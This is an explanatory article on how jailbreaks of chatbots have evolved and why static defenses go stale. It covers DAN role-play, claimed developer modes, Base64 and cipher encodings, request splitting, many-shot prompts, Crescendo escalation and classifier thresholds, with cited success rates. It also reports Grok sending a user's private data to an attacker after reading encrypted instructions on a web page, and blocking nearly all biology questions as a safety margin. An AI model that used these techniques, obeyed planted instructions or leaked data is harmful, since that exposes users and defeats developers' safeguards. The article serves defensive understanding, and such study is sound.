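# How quickly jailbreak techniques evolve and how fast static defenses go stale

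## What a jailbreak is and what defends against it

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model so that it answers requests its developer trained it to refuse. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them on huge amounts of text, then train them further to follow instructions and to refuse requests for things like malware or chemical weapons. Users have been posting jailbreaks on social media since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and developers have been patching them for about as long.

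A jailbreak needs no special access, because the attacker types into the same text box as every other user. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) describe an attacker who modifies a prompt that the model would refuse and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to the original prompt. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the modified prompt into an exploit, the wording that defeats the refusal, and a payload, the harmful question. If an exploit works with many payloads, other people can copy it and use it for their own purposes.

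Developers defend their models in two main ways. Safety training teaches the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Safety classifiers, which are either separate models or small detectors that read the main model's internal state, flag harmful prompts or answers. A defense is static if its operator leaves it unchanged after deployment. Static defenses can become less effective over time because attackers keep changing their methods.

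### The path of a request

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to purify a restricted chemical and wraps the question in a jailbreak. In a well-defended system, the prompt goes first to an input classifier, which can block it before the main model generates any text. The classifier processes only the prompt, so it has to predict what the answer would contain.

If the prompt passes, it reaches the main model, which receives the whole conversation and may refuse because of its safety training. Some developers add a detector at this stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes activation classifiers, which track patterns in the model's internal state as it writes. When the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses its output to the user and runs a separate check.

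The answer then has to get past an output classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Anthropic that scores the answer at every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts it off mid-stream if the score gets too high. Some harmful answers seem harmless without the question, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) switches to a classifier that reads the prompt and answer together. Reading both takes more compute, so a classifier that needs less compute runs first. In one version, this first classifier screened all traffic and passed about a tenth of it to the second.

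When a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the system sends the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it outright.

In the last layer, the operator reviews accounts and can consider many requests together, including ones that looked harmless separately. According to OpenAI's developer guide, when an organization's requests repeatedly score as high risk, the company returns an error, sends a warning email and, if the requests continue past a set period (usually seven days), cuts off access. OpenAI can also block a single end user if the developer has attached an identifier to each person's requests. For accounts it rates as higher risk, it switches Astra to a stricter setting that refuses more.

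Layers of defense help most when they fail on different attacks. If a classifier missed 5% of attacks and the model complied with 10%, and the two failures were independent, only 0.5% of attacks would get through both. Real failures overlap, because a disguise that gets past one system may well get past another. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to reduce the overlap.

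The layers also differ in how long they take to change. Retraining a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) is slow and expensive, and Piet and colleagues note that the safety training of deployed models is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. Retraining a classifier is a much smaller job, and they retrained theirs every week of the period they studied.

Developers seem to update production systems more slowly than that. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and on June 12 the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. By June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had a retrained classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms on routine coding. That took under three weeks with the model offline and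 the government waiting, so it is probably close to the fastest a large developer can manage. Rewriting the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier and retraining it was less urgent and took "several weeks", according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Adjusting a classifier's sensitivity or banning an account requires no training, so an operator could in principle do either the same day.

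### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

A classifier typically produces a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system flags the prompt or answer. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of attacks that the classifier fails to flag. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests.

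Harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks, so even a small false alarm rate produces many wrong flags. Suppose a service receives a million harmless prompts and 200 attacks a day, and its classifier misses 5% of the attacks. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it correctly flags 190 attacks and wrongly flags 1,000 harmless prompts, so about one flag in six is genuine. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it wrongly flags 10,000 harmless prompts, and roughly one flag in fifty is genuine. No team of reviewers could do much with that many false alarms, and a system that blocks flagged prompts automatically would annoy many customers.

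This is why researchers report detection at a fixed, very low false alarm rate. A miss rate alone means little, because a classifier could reach zero misses by flagging every prompt. Piet and colleagues compared detectors at a false alarm rate of 1% and found that Meta's PromptGuard missed 13.1% of jailbreaks, while their own regularly retrained detector missed 0.2%. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, their detector still missed only 0.3%, a sign that it separates jailbreaks from other prompts well.

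Deployed systems now operate at around these rates. Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds using a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Per million prompts, that is about 3,800 interruptions for the first system and 500 for the second.

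Developers sometimes deliberately accept far more false alarms. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway, and it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that missing a harmful one could be catastrophic. The August retraining cut these biology interruptions by about 85%. Anthropic attributed the improvement to a classifier that was better at telling harmless questions from risky ones. Raising the blocking threshold would instead have let more of both through.

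Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. An attack that gets past the defense can still fail, because the model may refuse or may misunderstand the disguised request and produce nonsense. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the prompt passes the defense and the answer is harmful. Its defense cut the success rate from 29.3% to 10.0% on one standard set of jailbreaks, and from 15.2% to 0.1% on a set that hides requests in computer code. It also wrongly flagged 2.2% of the prompts in a set of ordinary instructions. At a million ordinary prompts a day, that would be 22,000 wrong flags, so the success rates alone make the system look better than it would feel to use.

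Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because researchers disagree about what counts as a harmful answer. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic reply, whether or not it was accurate. Cunningham and colleagues graded answers against a checklist and required at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

### Universal and single-use jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is one technique that works for most harmful requests in a domain. With a single-use jailbreak, the attacker has to start again for each new request.

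Sharma and colleagues focused their defense on universal jailbreaks because of what a non-expert would need to make a weapon. Such a person has to get through many steps, needs specific instructions at each one, and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak that extracts one paragraph is of limited help, but one that reliably extracts detailed answers to nearly every question in the field in effect removes the model's safeguards. OpenAI reasons similarly about biological and chemical weapons. It worries less about a single response slipping past one layer of defense because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting.

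In practice, universality is a matter of degree. Cunningham and colleagues gave their testers eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks of Fable 5 into minor ones (which reach only into the safety margin), narrow harmful ones (which unlock a specific dangerous behavior), and universal ones. It classed the Amazon finding as minor, reasoning that several weaker models could find the same software flaws.

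A jailbreak can be severe even if it is narrow. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks gives a technique that works on only one vulnerability a zero for breadth, but reviewers can raise the overall rating if a single output, such as a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, is dangerous enough.

Universal jailbreaks differ from single-use ones mainly in that people share them, which affects how defenses age. Piet and colleagues included only universal jailbreaks in their data, partly because they believed these made up most of the jailbreaks then in circulation. When thousands of people copy a technique, a classifier has plenty of examples to learn from, whereas a single-use jailbreak may appear only once.

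### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs a fixed list of attack prompts against a defense. It takes little effort to run, is repeatable, and is well suited to checking that old jailbreaks have stayed fixed. In an adaptive test, the attacker designs an attack for the specific defense, observes how the defense responds, and tries again.

OpenAI ran both kinds of test on Astra with the production classifiers switched off, to test the model alone. For the static test, attacker models generated prompts designed to break earlier GPT models. Those earlier models did badly on it, so the comparison somewhat favors Astra. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, to test whether the training carried over to unfamiliar attacks. For the adaptive test, automated attackers held conversations with the model and changed their approach as they went. They had n attempts,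 and OpenAI counted a success for the model only if it resisted all n.

The number of attempts an attacker can make matters a lot. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of working, a defense would stop all of a hundred attempts only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). An attacker who learns from each failure should succeed even more often. A high score on a static test is therefore rather weak evidence of how a defense will fare against one determined person who can keep trying for a few hours.

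### Why safety training fails

The usual explanation for why jailbreaks work at all comes from Wei and colleagues, who proposed two causes in 2023.

Wei and colleagues called one cause of successful jailbreaks "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing very unlikely text. To test this explanation, the researchers took one such attack, which had worked on 25% of their harmful prompts against GPT-4, and reversed its instructions. The success rate fell to zero, so the attack had depended on those instructions.

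The other cause is mismatched generalization, in which safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model understands. A model learns rare languages, codes and formats from its vast original training data, but the examples that teach it to refuse are mostly plain requests. If someone writes a harmful request in one of these rarer forms, the model may understand it without having learned to refuse it.

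To test the idea, Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including controls, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful prompts drawn from the developers' own red-teaming (authorized attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses). Anthropic had apparently trained Claude against harmful role-play, and role-play attacks that worked on GPT-4 failed on it every time. Claude also refused a harmless request written as role-play, presumably because of that training. Yet for each of the 32 prompts, at least one of 28 attack methods succeeded against Claude. Wei and colleagues called this an adaptive attack, but it only picks the best method from a fixed list, and an attacker who invents new methods would be harder to stop.

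They also argued that bigger models would not solve the problem. Competing objectives come from what developers train the model to do, and size does not change that. Mismatched generalization could get worse, because a more capable model understands more kinds of input. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests in a common text encoding, whereas GPT-4 could read them and answered about a third of the harmful ones. They proposed "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot read a disguised message cannot flag it. This is a problem for defenses that rely on small, cheap classifiers. Detectors that read the main model's internal state may partly avoid it, because they can use the larger model's understanding.

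Wei and colleagues acknowledged that this was a hypothesis about commercial models whose training they could not inspect. Later researchers have mostly taken it as a starting point. The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applied both causes to models that accept images as well as text, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refined them according to the kinds of language used at each stage of training. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested mismatched generalization on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. A single known technique succeeded in one of seven categories of harm, and combinations succeeded in up to five. The test was small, and some of the techniques also exploit the model's tendency to be helpful, so it does not cleanly separate the two causes.

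Safety training can evidently help against attacks beyond the examples it uses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the previous model, and that it also improved against attackers that had played no part in its training. An 8.5% failure rate is still high, though, when an attacker can keep trying.

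A classifier can have the same gap because it also learns from a limited set of examples. Yin and colleagues write that classifiers trained on known attacks do well on similar attacks but may lag behind new ones, and that broadening their coverage can lead them to flag more harmless requests.

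## Role-play prompts and encoded requests

People wrote the first two families of jailbreaks by hand. In a role-play jailbreak, the attacker gives the model a character to play or claims special permission, so that refusing would mean breaking character or disobeying. In an encoded jailbreak, the attacker disguises the request in a form the model can read but has not learned to refuse. The two families correspond roughly to competing objectives and mismatched generalization, the two causes of failure Wei and colleagues proposed.

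### "Do Anything Now"

The best-known jailbreak, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), began on Reddit in December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), a 22-year-old college student told the chatbot to pretend to be DAN, a character with no rules. Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture, dates the first guide to December 15 and credits a different user.

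New versions followed quickly. DAN 2.0 appeared the next day, 3.0 on January 9, 2023, and 5.0 on February 4. Vice dated both DAN 6.0 and a "Simple DAN" to February 7, and Futurism mentioned a 7.0 around the same time.

Users rewrote the DAN prompt because it kept failing. Within days of the original post, some found that ChatGPT refused certain questions even in character. Later, asking it to "pretend" was no longer enough. DAN 5.0 added a game in which the chatbot lost points for refusing and would supposedly cease to exist at zero. Users could not carry out this threat, but it worked anyway. The computer scientist Luis Ceze told The Washington Post that such models predict likely words, and a likely reply to a death threat is a frightened, obedient one.

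OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, so the evidence that it was patching ChatGPT against the prompt comes mostly from users. That evidence is suggestive but weak, because ChatGPT can answer the same prompt differently on different days.

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted over a year, grouped them by wording, and took five from each of the 11 largest groups. They tried each of these prompts five times with each of 390 forbidden questions. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, and the best one succeeded 99.8% of the time.

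The average makes the jailbreaks look stronger than they were. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions with no jailbreak, because the set included topics such as political lobbying and financial advice. Questions about illegal activity are a better guide to the jailbreaks' effect. The prompts raised the success rate on those questions from 5.3% to 51.7%.

The same prompts did almost as well on the June version (67.1%) but fell to 10.3% on the November one. This is hard to reconcile with the account of a patch every few days. Perhaps the early patches covered only particular wordings, or applied to the ChatGPT website but not to the versions OpenAI offered to developers, which Shen and colleagues tested.

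The November version also refused to add one and one when the question was attached to a jailbreak prompt. It apparently detected the prompts themselves, regardless of the request. This defense is simple and effective against people who copy and paste prompts, but it is fragile. Altering 10% of the words in the most effective remaining prompt raised its success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Three prompts from smaller groups still worked over 80% of the time without any changes.

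### Fiction, authority and rulebooks

Other jailbreak prompts soon followed DAN, and many relied less on giving the model a character to play than on claiming that it had permission to break its rules. From February 2023, a large group of prompts in the data claimed that ChatGPT was running in a "developer mode" where the usual rules did not apply. These prompts averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the basic DAN group. Some attackers set their request in a fictional world. Others told the model to discard its developer's instructions and supplied replacement guidelines, an early form of the policy-document framing, in which the prompt imitates an official set of rules. A group that appeared after May 2023 asserted that the conversation was an exception to the normal ethical rules.

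A chatbot usually can't check such claims, because the developer's real instructions and the user's invented ones both reach it as text. Models do give extra weight to the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that normally comes from whoever is running the service. Wei and colleagues tested a role-play prompt on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. It failed on all of them when sent as an ordinary user message, but succeeded on 53% when used as the system prompt. An ordinary user cannot write the system prompt, but a model may give some of the same weight to a message that looks like official policy.

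### Why a persona can outweigh a refusal

After its initial training, a language model can continue text in almost any voice. Developers then train it to play one character, a helpful assistant that refuses harmful requests. If an attacker gets the model to play a different character, it may no longer refuse them.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models playing 275 roles. They found that the main difference between roles was how closely each resembled the default assistant. Pushing a model's internal state slightly away from the assistant made it more willing to take on another identity completely. Holding the state within its normal range reduced harmful answers, including under persona-based jailbreaks. They concluded that training only "loosely tethers" a model to its assistant character.

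In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) strengthened the internal pattern for a compliant character in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The model's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing the pattern at a late stage of processing brought the rate back to 96.8%, while removing a random pattern had no effect. They infer that the model still computes the decision to refuse, but the persona keeps that decision from reaching the answer.

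That fits the history of DAN well but does not prove that DAN worked this way. Zhong and Li edited the internals of two small models and did not test typed role-play prompts. Also, 56% of Llama's altered answers were incoherent or only partly usable, so most of the lost refusals did not turn into useful harmful answers.

If the persona is a separate problem from the refusal, training a model to refuse more strongly should help only partly. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found this in some less common types of model. Role-play attacks still succeeded 38% of the time when the paper's method was used to strengthen refusal, and 79.5% of the time when only the persona was suppressed. Doing both lowered the rate to 17.5%. The result may not carry over to transformers, the design behind nearly all well-known chatbots, because the persona and refusal patterns were related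 differently in them.

Personas can also make a model safer. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), giving a model the role of a safety monitor raised its refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a standard set of attacks, from 53.2% to 70.9%. As the title suggests, expert personas also reduced accuracy.

### Role-play against newer models

Developers responded to role-play prompts mainly by training models against them. Claude v1.3, which apparently had this training, still answered three of the 32 harmful requests under one of the role-play prompts that Wei and colleagues tried.

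More capable models may also be harder to sway with a persona. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, tested 16 models and found that personas affected refusals less in more capable models. This is indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because the study used ordinary demographic identities and counted refusals of harmless tasks.

Some models are still easy to sway with a persona. *PersonaHate* (2026), which set out to generate hateful text for training detectors, compared direct requests with requests that included one of 100 personas. Personas cut refusals from 96.2% to 29.5% on GPT-4o-mini, from 100% to 79.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 100% to 87.7% on Claude 3 Haiku. None of these is a current frontier model, and the paper detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which would miss refusals worded differently. Still, the differences between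 the three models are large enough to suggest that resistance depends a lot on how each developer trained its model.

Filters have improved too. In 2023, Shen and colleagues put three external filters in front of GPT-3.5, and the best cut the average attack success rate by only 9.1 percentage points. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested later attacks against newer filters. One attack, which places the request inside layers of fictional scenes, succeeded between 0% and 62% of the time on five small open models. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 87% to 90% of that attack's prompts. A second attack, which also rewrites the request, succeeded more often (56% to 88%), and Llama Guard flagged 81% to 99% of the prompts. Fiction seems to work better against the models than against the classifier, probably because the harmful request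 is still readable.

### Ciphers, translations and fragments

Encoded requests are nearly as old as DAN. In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the computer scientist Boaz Barak posted that he had jailbroken it by writing to it in Morse code. Other people used simple ciphers, deliberate misspellings, look-alike characters, and Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Some split a request into harmless-looking pieces and had the model reassemble them.

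Attackers can also disguise a request by translating it into a less common language. Wei and colleagues listed translation as an attack but did not measure it. Developers had reported that safety training carries over between languages, but Wei and colleagues thought the success of Base64 was a reason to be cautious about how far it carries over.

Their measurements on other techniques show a striking difference between the two families. These are the success rates on their 32 harmful prompts:

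| Technique | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring character prompt | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Claimed developer mode | 78% | 53% | 0% |
| Developer mode, second variant | 97% | 50% | 9% |
| Base64 | 3% | 34% | 38% |

Role-play prompts worked less well on the stronger models than on GPT-3.5, but Base64-encoded requests worked better, because GPT-3.5 mostly could not read them. Claude's training against role-play did not protect it against Base64, which succeeded slightly more often on Claude than on GPT-4.

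A gain in ability can turn a harmless encoding into a working attack. In 2023, when prompts were written in a simple letter-substitution cipher, 62% of GPT-4's answers and 91% of Claude's were too muddled to classify. Wei and colleagues suggested that GPT-5 might be able to read the cipher. Models can also devise ways to disguise a request themselves. When the researchers asked for one, Claude chose Base64 and GPT-4 chose Spanish with some letters swapped for numbers. A defender who makes a list of known encodings will therefore need a longer list for the next model.

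Splitting up requests also worked. An automated version, in which GPT-4 picked the sensitive phrases to split, succeeded on 34% of prompts against GPT-4 and 59% against Claude. The strongest attacks combined several simple techniques and reached 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude. So many combinations are possible that it is hard to train against them one at a time.

### What a filter can read

A small classifier may be unable to decode a cipher that the model it protects can read. Xin and colleagues tested an attack that hides an encrypted request inside a programming task. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged between 2% and 5% of these prompts, and Llama Guard flagged 35% to 56%. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model that reasons before it answers, flagged 97% to 99%. The results clearly illustrate Wei and colleagues' argument that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect,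 but running every prompt through a reasoning model would be expensive.

A filter can also flag a prompt for looking odd, without decoding it. This is presumably why Meta's small PromptGuard flagged all the encrypted prompts aimed at four of the five models. But programmers routinely paste code and encoded data into chatbots, so a filter that treats strange-looking text as an attack will interrupt many of them.

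Xin and colleagues found that nearly every attack they tried could be caught by at least one filter. They argue, fairly, that earlier studies exaggerated the danger by testing models without filters. But "at least one filter" is a generous standard, because an operator who ran all the filters would also get all their false alarms. The attackers had also mostly designed these techniques to beat models rather than filters.

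Attackers who aim at filters have had more success. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production* (2025) reports a technique that succeeded on all 12 test prompts against Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek and Grok 3, and on 11 of 12 against Mistral's chatbot. After Anthropic trained its input classifiers to block ciphers, its testers hid requests in scattered fragments and coded vocabulary instead. Those attacks led to the redesign that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

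### The encrypted prompts of August 2026

In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI published a newer version of the encoding attack, which it named "cryptographic context injection". According to SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026), the attack gets past filters because they check text as it arrives, and the harmful instructions become readable only later, when the system decrypts them with its own tools.

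The technique affected xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini differently. On Gemini it was an ordinary jailbreak, and the user obtained several paragraphs of content that the safety filters normally suppress. On Grok it was a way to steal data from a user who had not tried to jailbreak anything. The attacker planted the encrypted instructions on a web page, and when a user asked Grok to examine the page, Grok sent that user's private information to the attacker.

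Adversa reported the attack to xAI on June 3 and followed up twice in August without a reply. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported on August 20 that Grok was still leaking data, 78 days after the first report. Google's vulnerability reporting program excludes jailbreaks, so the researchers could not use it to report the Gemini problem. The attack had nevertheless become less successful on Gemini by August, but the researchers did not know whether Google had changed its filters, its model or both.

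Neither account gives a success rate, so it is unclear how reliable the technique was. In 2023 the question was whether a model could decode a cipher by itself. A model that can run programs can decode text it couldn't read unaided, so a filter now also has to account for what the model's tools can decode.

### What obfuscation costs the attacker

Disguising a request tends to make the answer worse. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), a benchmark that scores how useful a jailbroken answer is, contains an early sign of this. Its instructions required graders to heavily mark down long, incomprehensible strings, which were probably failed Base64 answers.

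Cunningham and colleagues measured how much accuracy Claude Opus 4 lost on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, under two attacks that split up the request and disguise the output. The model answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without an attack, 32.3% under one attack, and 49% under the other.

Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. Someone using the first attack to get help with chemistry would get answers to hard questions that were little better than random, and a non-expert could not tell which ones were right.

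Attackers can choose the disguise that reduces the model's accuracy least, so developers can't count on a loss of about 40 points as built-in protection. These two attacks are similar in design, but one reduced accuracy far less than the other, which suggests that a third might reduce it even less. Cunningham and colleagues also concluded that attackers could probably find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

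The difference grows when a task has several steps. If someone needs five correct answers in a row, and each is independently right at the rates above, the undisguised model would get all five about 22% of the time. That falls to about 3% under the milder attack and about 0.4% under the harsher one, so a 17-point gap between the two attacks on a single question can become an eightfold difference over five. Real tasks are messier than this, and an attacker can ask again.

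Two attacks on one model are limited evidence, and better models may lose less. For instance, a model that decrypts text with a program does not have to work through the cipher. Role-play prompts leave the request in plain language, so they may not cause this loss.

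## Many-shot prompts and multi-turn conversations

Role-play prompts and encoded requests usually fit into one fairly short message. In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic and Microsoft described two kinds of jailbreak that need more text. In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker sends a very long prompt filled with examples of a chatbot complying with harmful requests. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker starts with harmless questions and works toward the harmful one over several messages. Both depend on the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once.

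### Learning from bad examples

Language models pick up patterns from their prompts. If a prompt contains several English sentences, each followed by a French translation, the model will usually translate the next sentence without retraining. Researchers call this in-context learning.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on safety training that fills a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then ends with the question the attacker wants answered. The attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with five exchanges but worked consistently with 256. About 128 were enough to make all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, give answers typical of a psychopath on a yes/no personality test, though that is a much milder failure than helping with a weapon.

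A varied set of harmful examples worked even when none of them covered the topic of the final question, but examples from a single unrelated topic did not work. Anil and colleagues therefore suggest that a long and varied enough prompt could be a universal jailbreak. The basic attack required developer access, because ordinary chat websites did not let users insert invented assistant replies.

### The power law

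The effect of adding examples follows a simple formula:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after n examples, and E means an average over many harmful questions. The left side is large when the answer is very unlikely and zero when it is certain. C sets the starting level, the exponent α sets how quickly the model learns from additional examples, and K is a floor that the left side cannot fall below, however many examples are added. If K is zero, the formula gives a straight line on logarithmic axes, where C determines the intercept and α determines the slope.

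Suppose, with made-up numbers, that C is 10, α is 0.5 and K is zero. The probability of the harmful answer is about 0.005% with one example, 8% with 16 and 54% with 256. If safety training doubles C to 20, the probability with one example falls to about two in a billion, and anyone testing with short prompts would think the problem was solved. But an attacker could get back to 54% by using 1,024 examples.

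Anil and colleagues found roughly this when they fine-tuned models. Ordinary safety training raised the intercept, so attackers needed more examples, but it did not flatten the slope. Training on many-shot attacks had the same result, though those attacks contained at most ten examples. Longer ones might have done more, and the researchers did not rule out that a different kind of training would work. They also found that adding a second jailbreak to the prompt could undo some of the gain.

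Two other results made them pessimistic about removing the slope. Larger models learned faster from examples, so they were easier to attack this way. In-context learning on harmless tasks also followed the same kind of power law, which suggests that the attack relies on the same mechanism as a feature customers want. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) later reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B.

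Changing the prompt before it reached the model was more promising. Anil and colleagues tried two such defenses on an attack with 205 examples, which succeeded 61% of the time on questions about deception. Adding examples of refusals before the prompt lowered the success rate only to 54%, while adding written warnings before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. That is an impressive result for a defense that only adds text, but they had not yet measured how the warnings affected harmless prompts, and the attack was not designed to overcome them.

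### Gradual escalation

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) named their multi-turn jailbreak Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker opens with a general question related to the goal, then asks for a little more each turn, building on the model's replies. The researchers compare it to the foot-in-the-door technique in sales, where agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one.

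The Crescendo multi-turn jailbreak, tried by hand on seven chatbots and models with ten tasks each, succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations within four attempts. The tasks ranged from a profane rant to a drug recipe. An automated version succeeded in 56.2% of attempts on GPT-4 and 82.6% on Gemini Pro. With ten attempts per task, it succeeded at least once on 49 of 50 tasks for GPT-4 and on all 50 for Gemini Pro.

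A small experiment on Llama 2 70B helps explain why Crescendo works. The researchers used a three-message conversation that ended with a request for a paragraph containing a swear word, and they estimated compliance from the likely first word of the reply. The last request succeeded 99.9% of the time after both earlier messages, but only 17.3% of the time without the first. When the last message named the word instead of referring back to it, the success rate fell below 1%, even after both earlier messages.

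This was one mild task on one model, but it shows how a filter that judges one message at a time can miss a multi-turn attack. The final message that worked contained nothing objectionable, while the version that a filter could have flagged failed. An output filter has a better chance of catching the attack, because the harmful material has to appear in an answer eventually. In the manual tests, after Gemini Pro had complied, its answers triggered Google's output filter on two of the ten tasks.

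Multi-turn attacks have also gotten past defenses inside the model. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a model with "circuit breakers", a form of training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time. This figure is approximate because the automated scorers' judgments did not always match the paper's definition of success.

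### Do the turns themselves matter?

Later attacks, such as ActorAttack, Tempest and X-Teaming, which *THRD* (2026) describes, mostly automate the planning of the conversation. Their success rates are often much higher than those of single prompts. *AutoAdv* (2025), for instance, reports a success rate of 86% for its automated attacker over five turns, compared with 35% in one turn. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that success rose with the number of turns, and that prompts that were harmless alone became effective attacks in a dialogue.

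Multi-turn attacks may succeed more often partly because they allow more attempts. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a higher success rate can come from a larger search budget instead of a better method. *M2S* (2025) merged multi-turn attacks into single prompts, which often worked as well as the original conversations or better. In *PsychJail* (2026), which tested persuasion tactics on four models, the opening turn largely determined whether an attack succeeded.

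In multi-turn jailbreaks, the accumulated text probably matters more than the back-and-forth, which makes them closely related to many-shot jailbreaks. The attacker uses the back-and-forth to find text that works.

### New abilities, new attacks

Many-shot jailbreaking became practical because developers gave their models longer context windows. According to Anil and colleagues, these windows grew during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to as many as 10 million. Russinovich and colleagues tried to run a 128-example attack for comparison, but its 33,000 tokens did not fit into the standard version of GPT-4, which accepted 8,000. They had to switch to a version with a longer window and cut the attack to 100 examples. The shorter window had been protecting the standard version, although nobody had designed it as a defense.

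Memory also makes models more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) notes that models with short context windows, or with no record of the conversation, are inherently more resistant to Crescendo. They are also much less useful, so developers are unlikely to go back to them.

A defense can therefore go stale even if attackers learn nothing new. Anil and colleagues thought that raising the intercept might be enough for a model with a limited context window, because the attacker would run out of room. If the developer then lengthens the window, the same safety training may no longer be enough. If each example were as long as those in the 33,000-token attack, the 1,024 examples in the made-up case above would take about 264,000 tokens. That is far too many for any version of GPT-4 that Russinovich and colleagues used, but less than 3% of a 10-million-token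 window. Anil and colleagues called longer context a "seemingly innocuous update" that allowed an attack developers had not anticipated.

The same pattern appeared when GPT-4 became able to read Base64 and when chatbots gained tools that could decrypt text. Operators therefore have a reason to retest their defenses whenever the model changes, as well as when new jailbreaks appear. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) argue in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* that testing and tuning have to be repeated for every new configuration, including a new system prompt. Since that is impractical at scale, they propose estimating a new system's weaknesses from those of similar models.

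### Cisco's tests and the 88% headline

In July 2026, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reported that researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, had got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline also said that attack success rates "hit 88%", but the article, which relied on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, gives no success rate for the biology test. It also doesn't explain how Cisco scored the answers, so it is unclear how often the attacks worked or how useful the information was.

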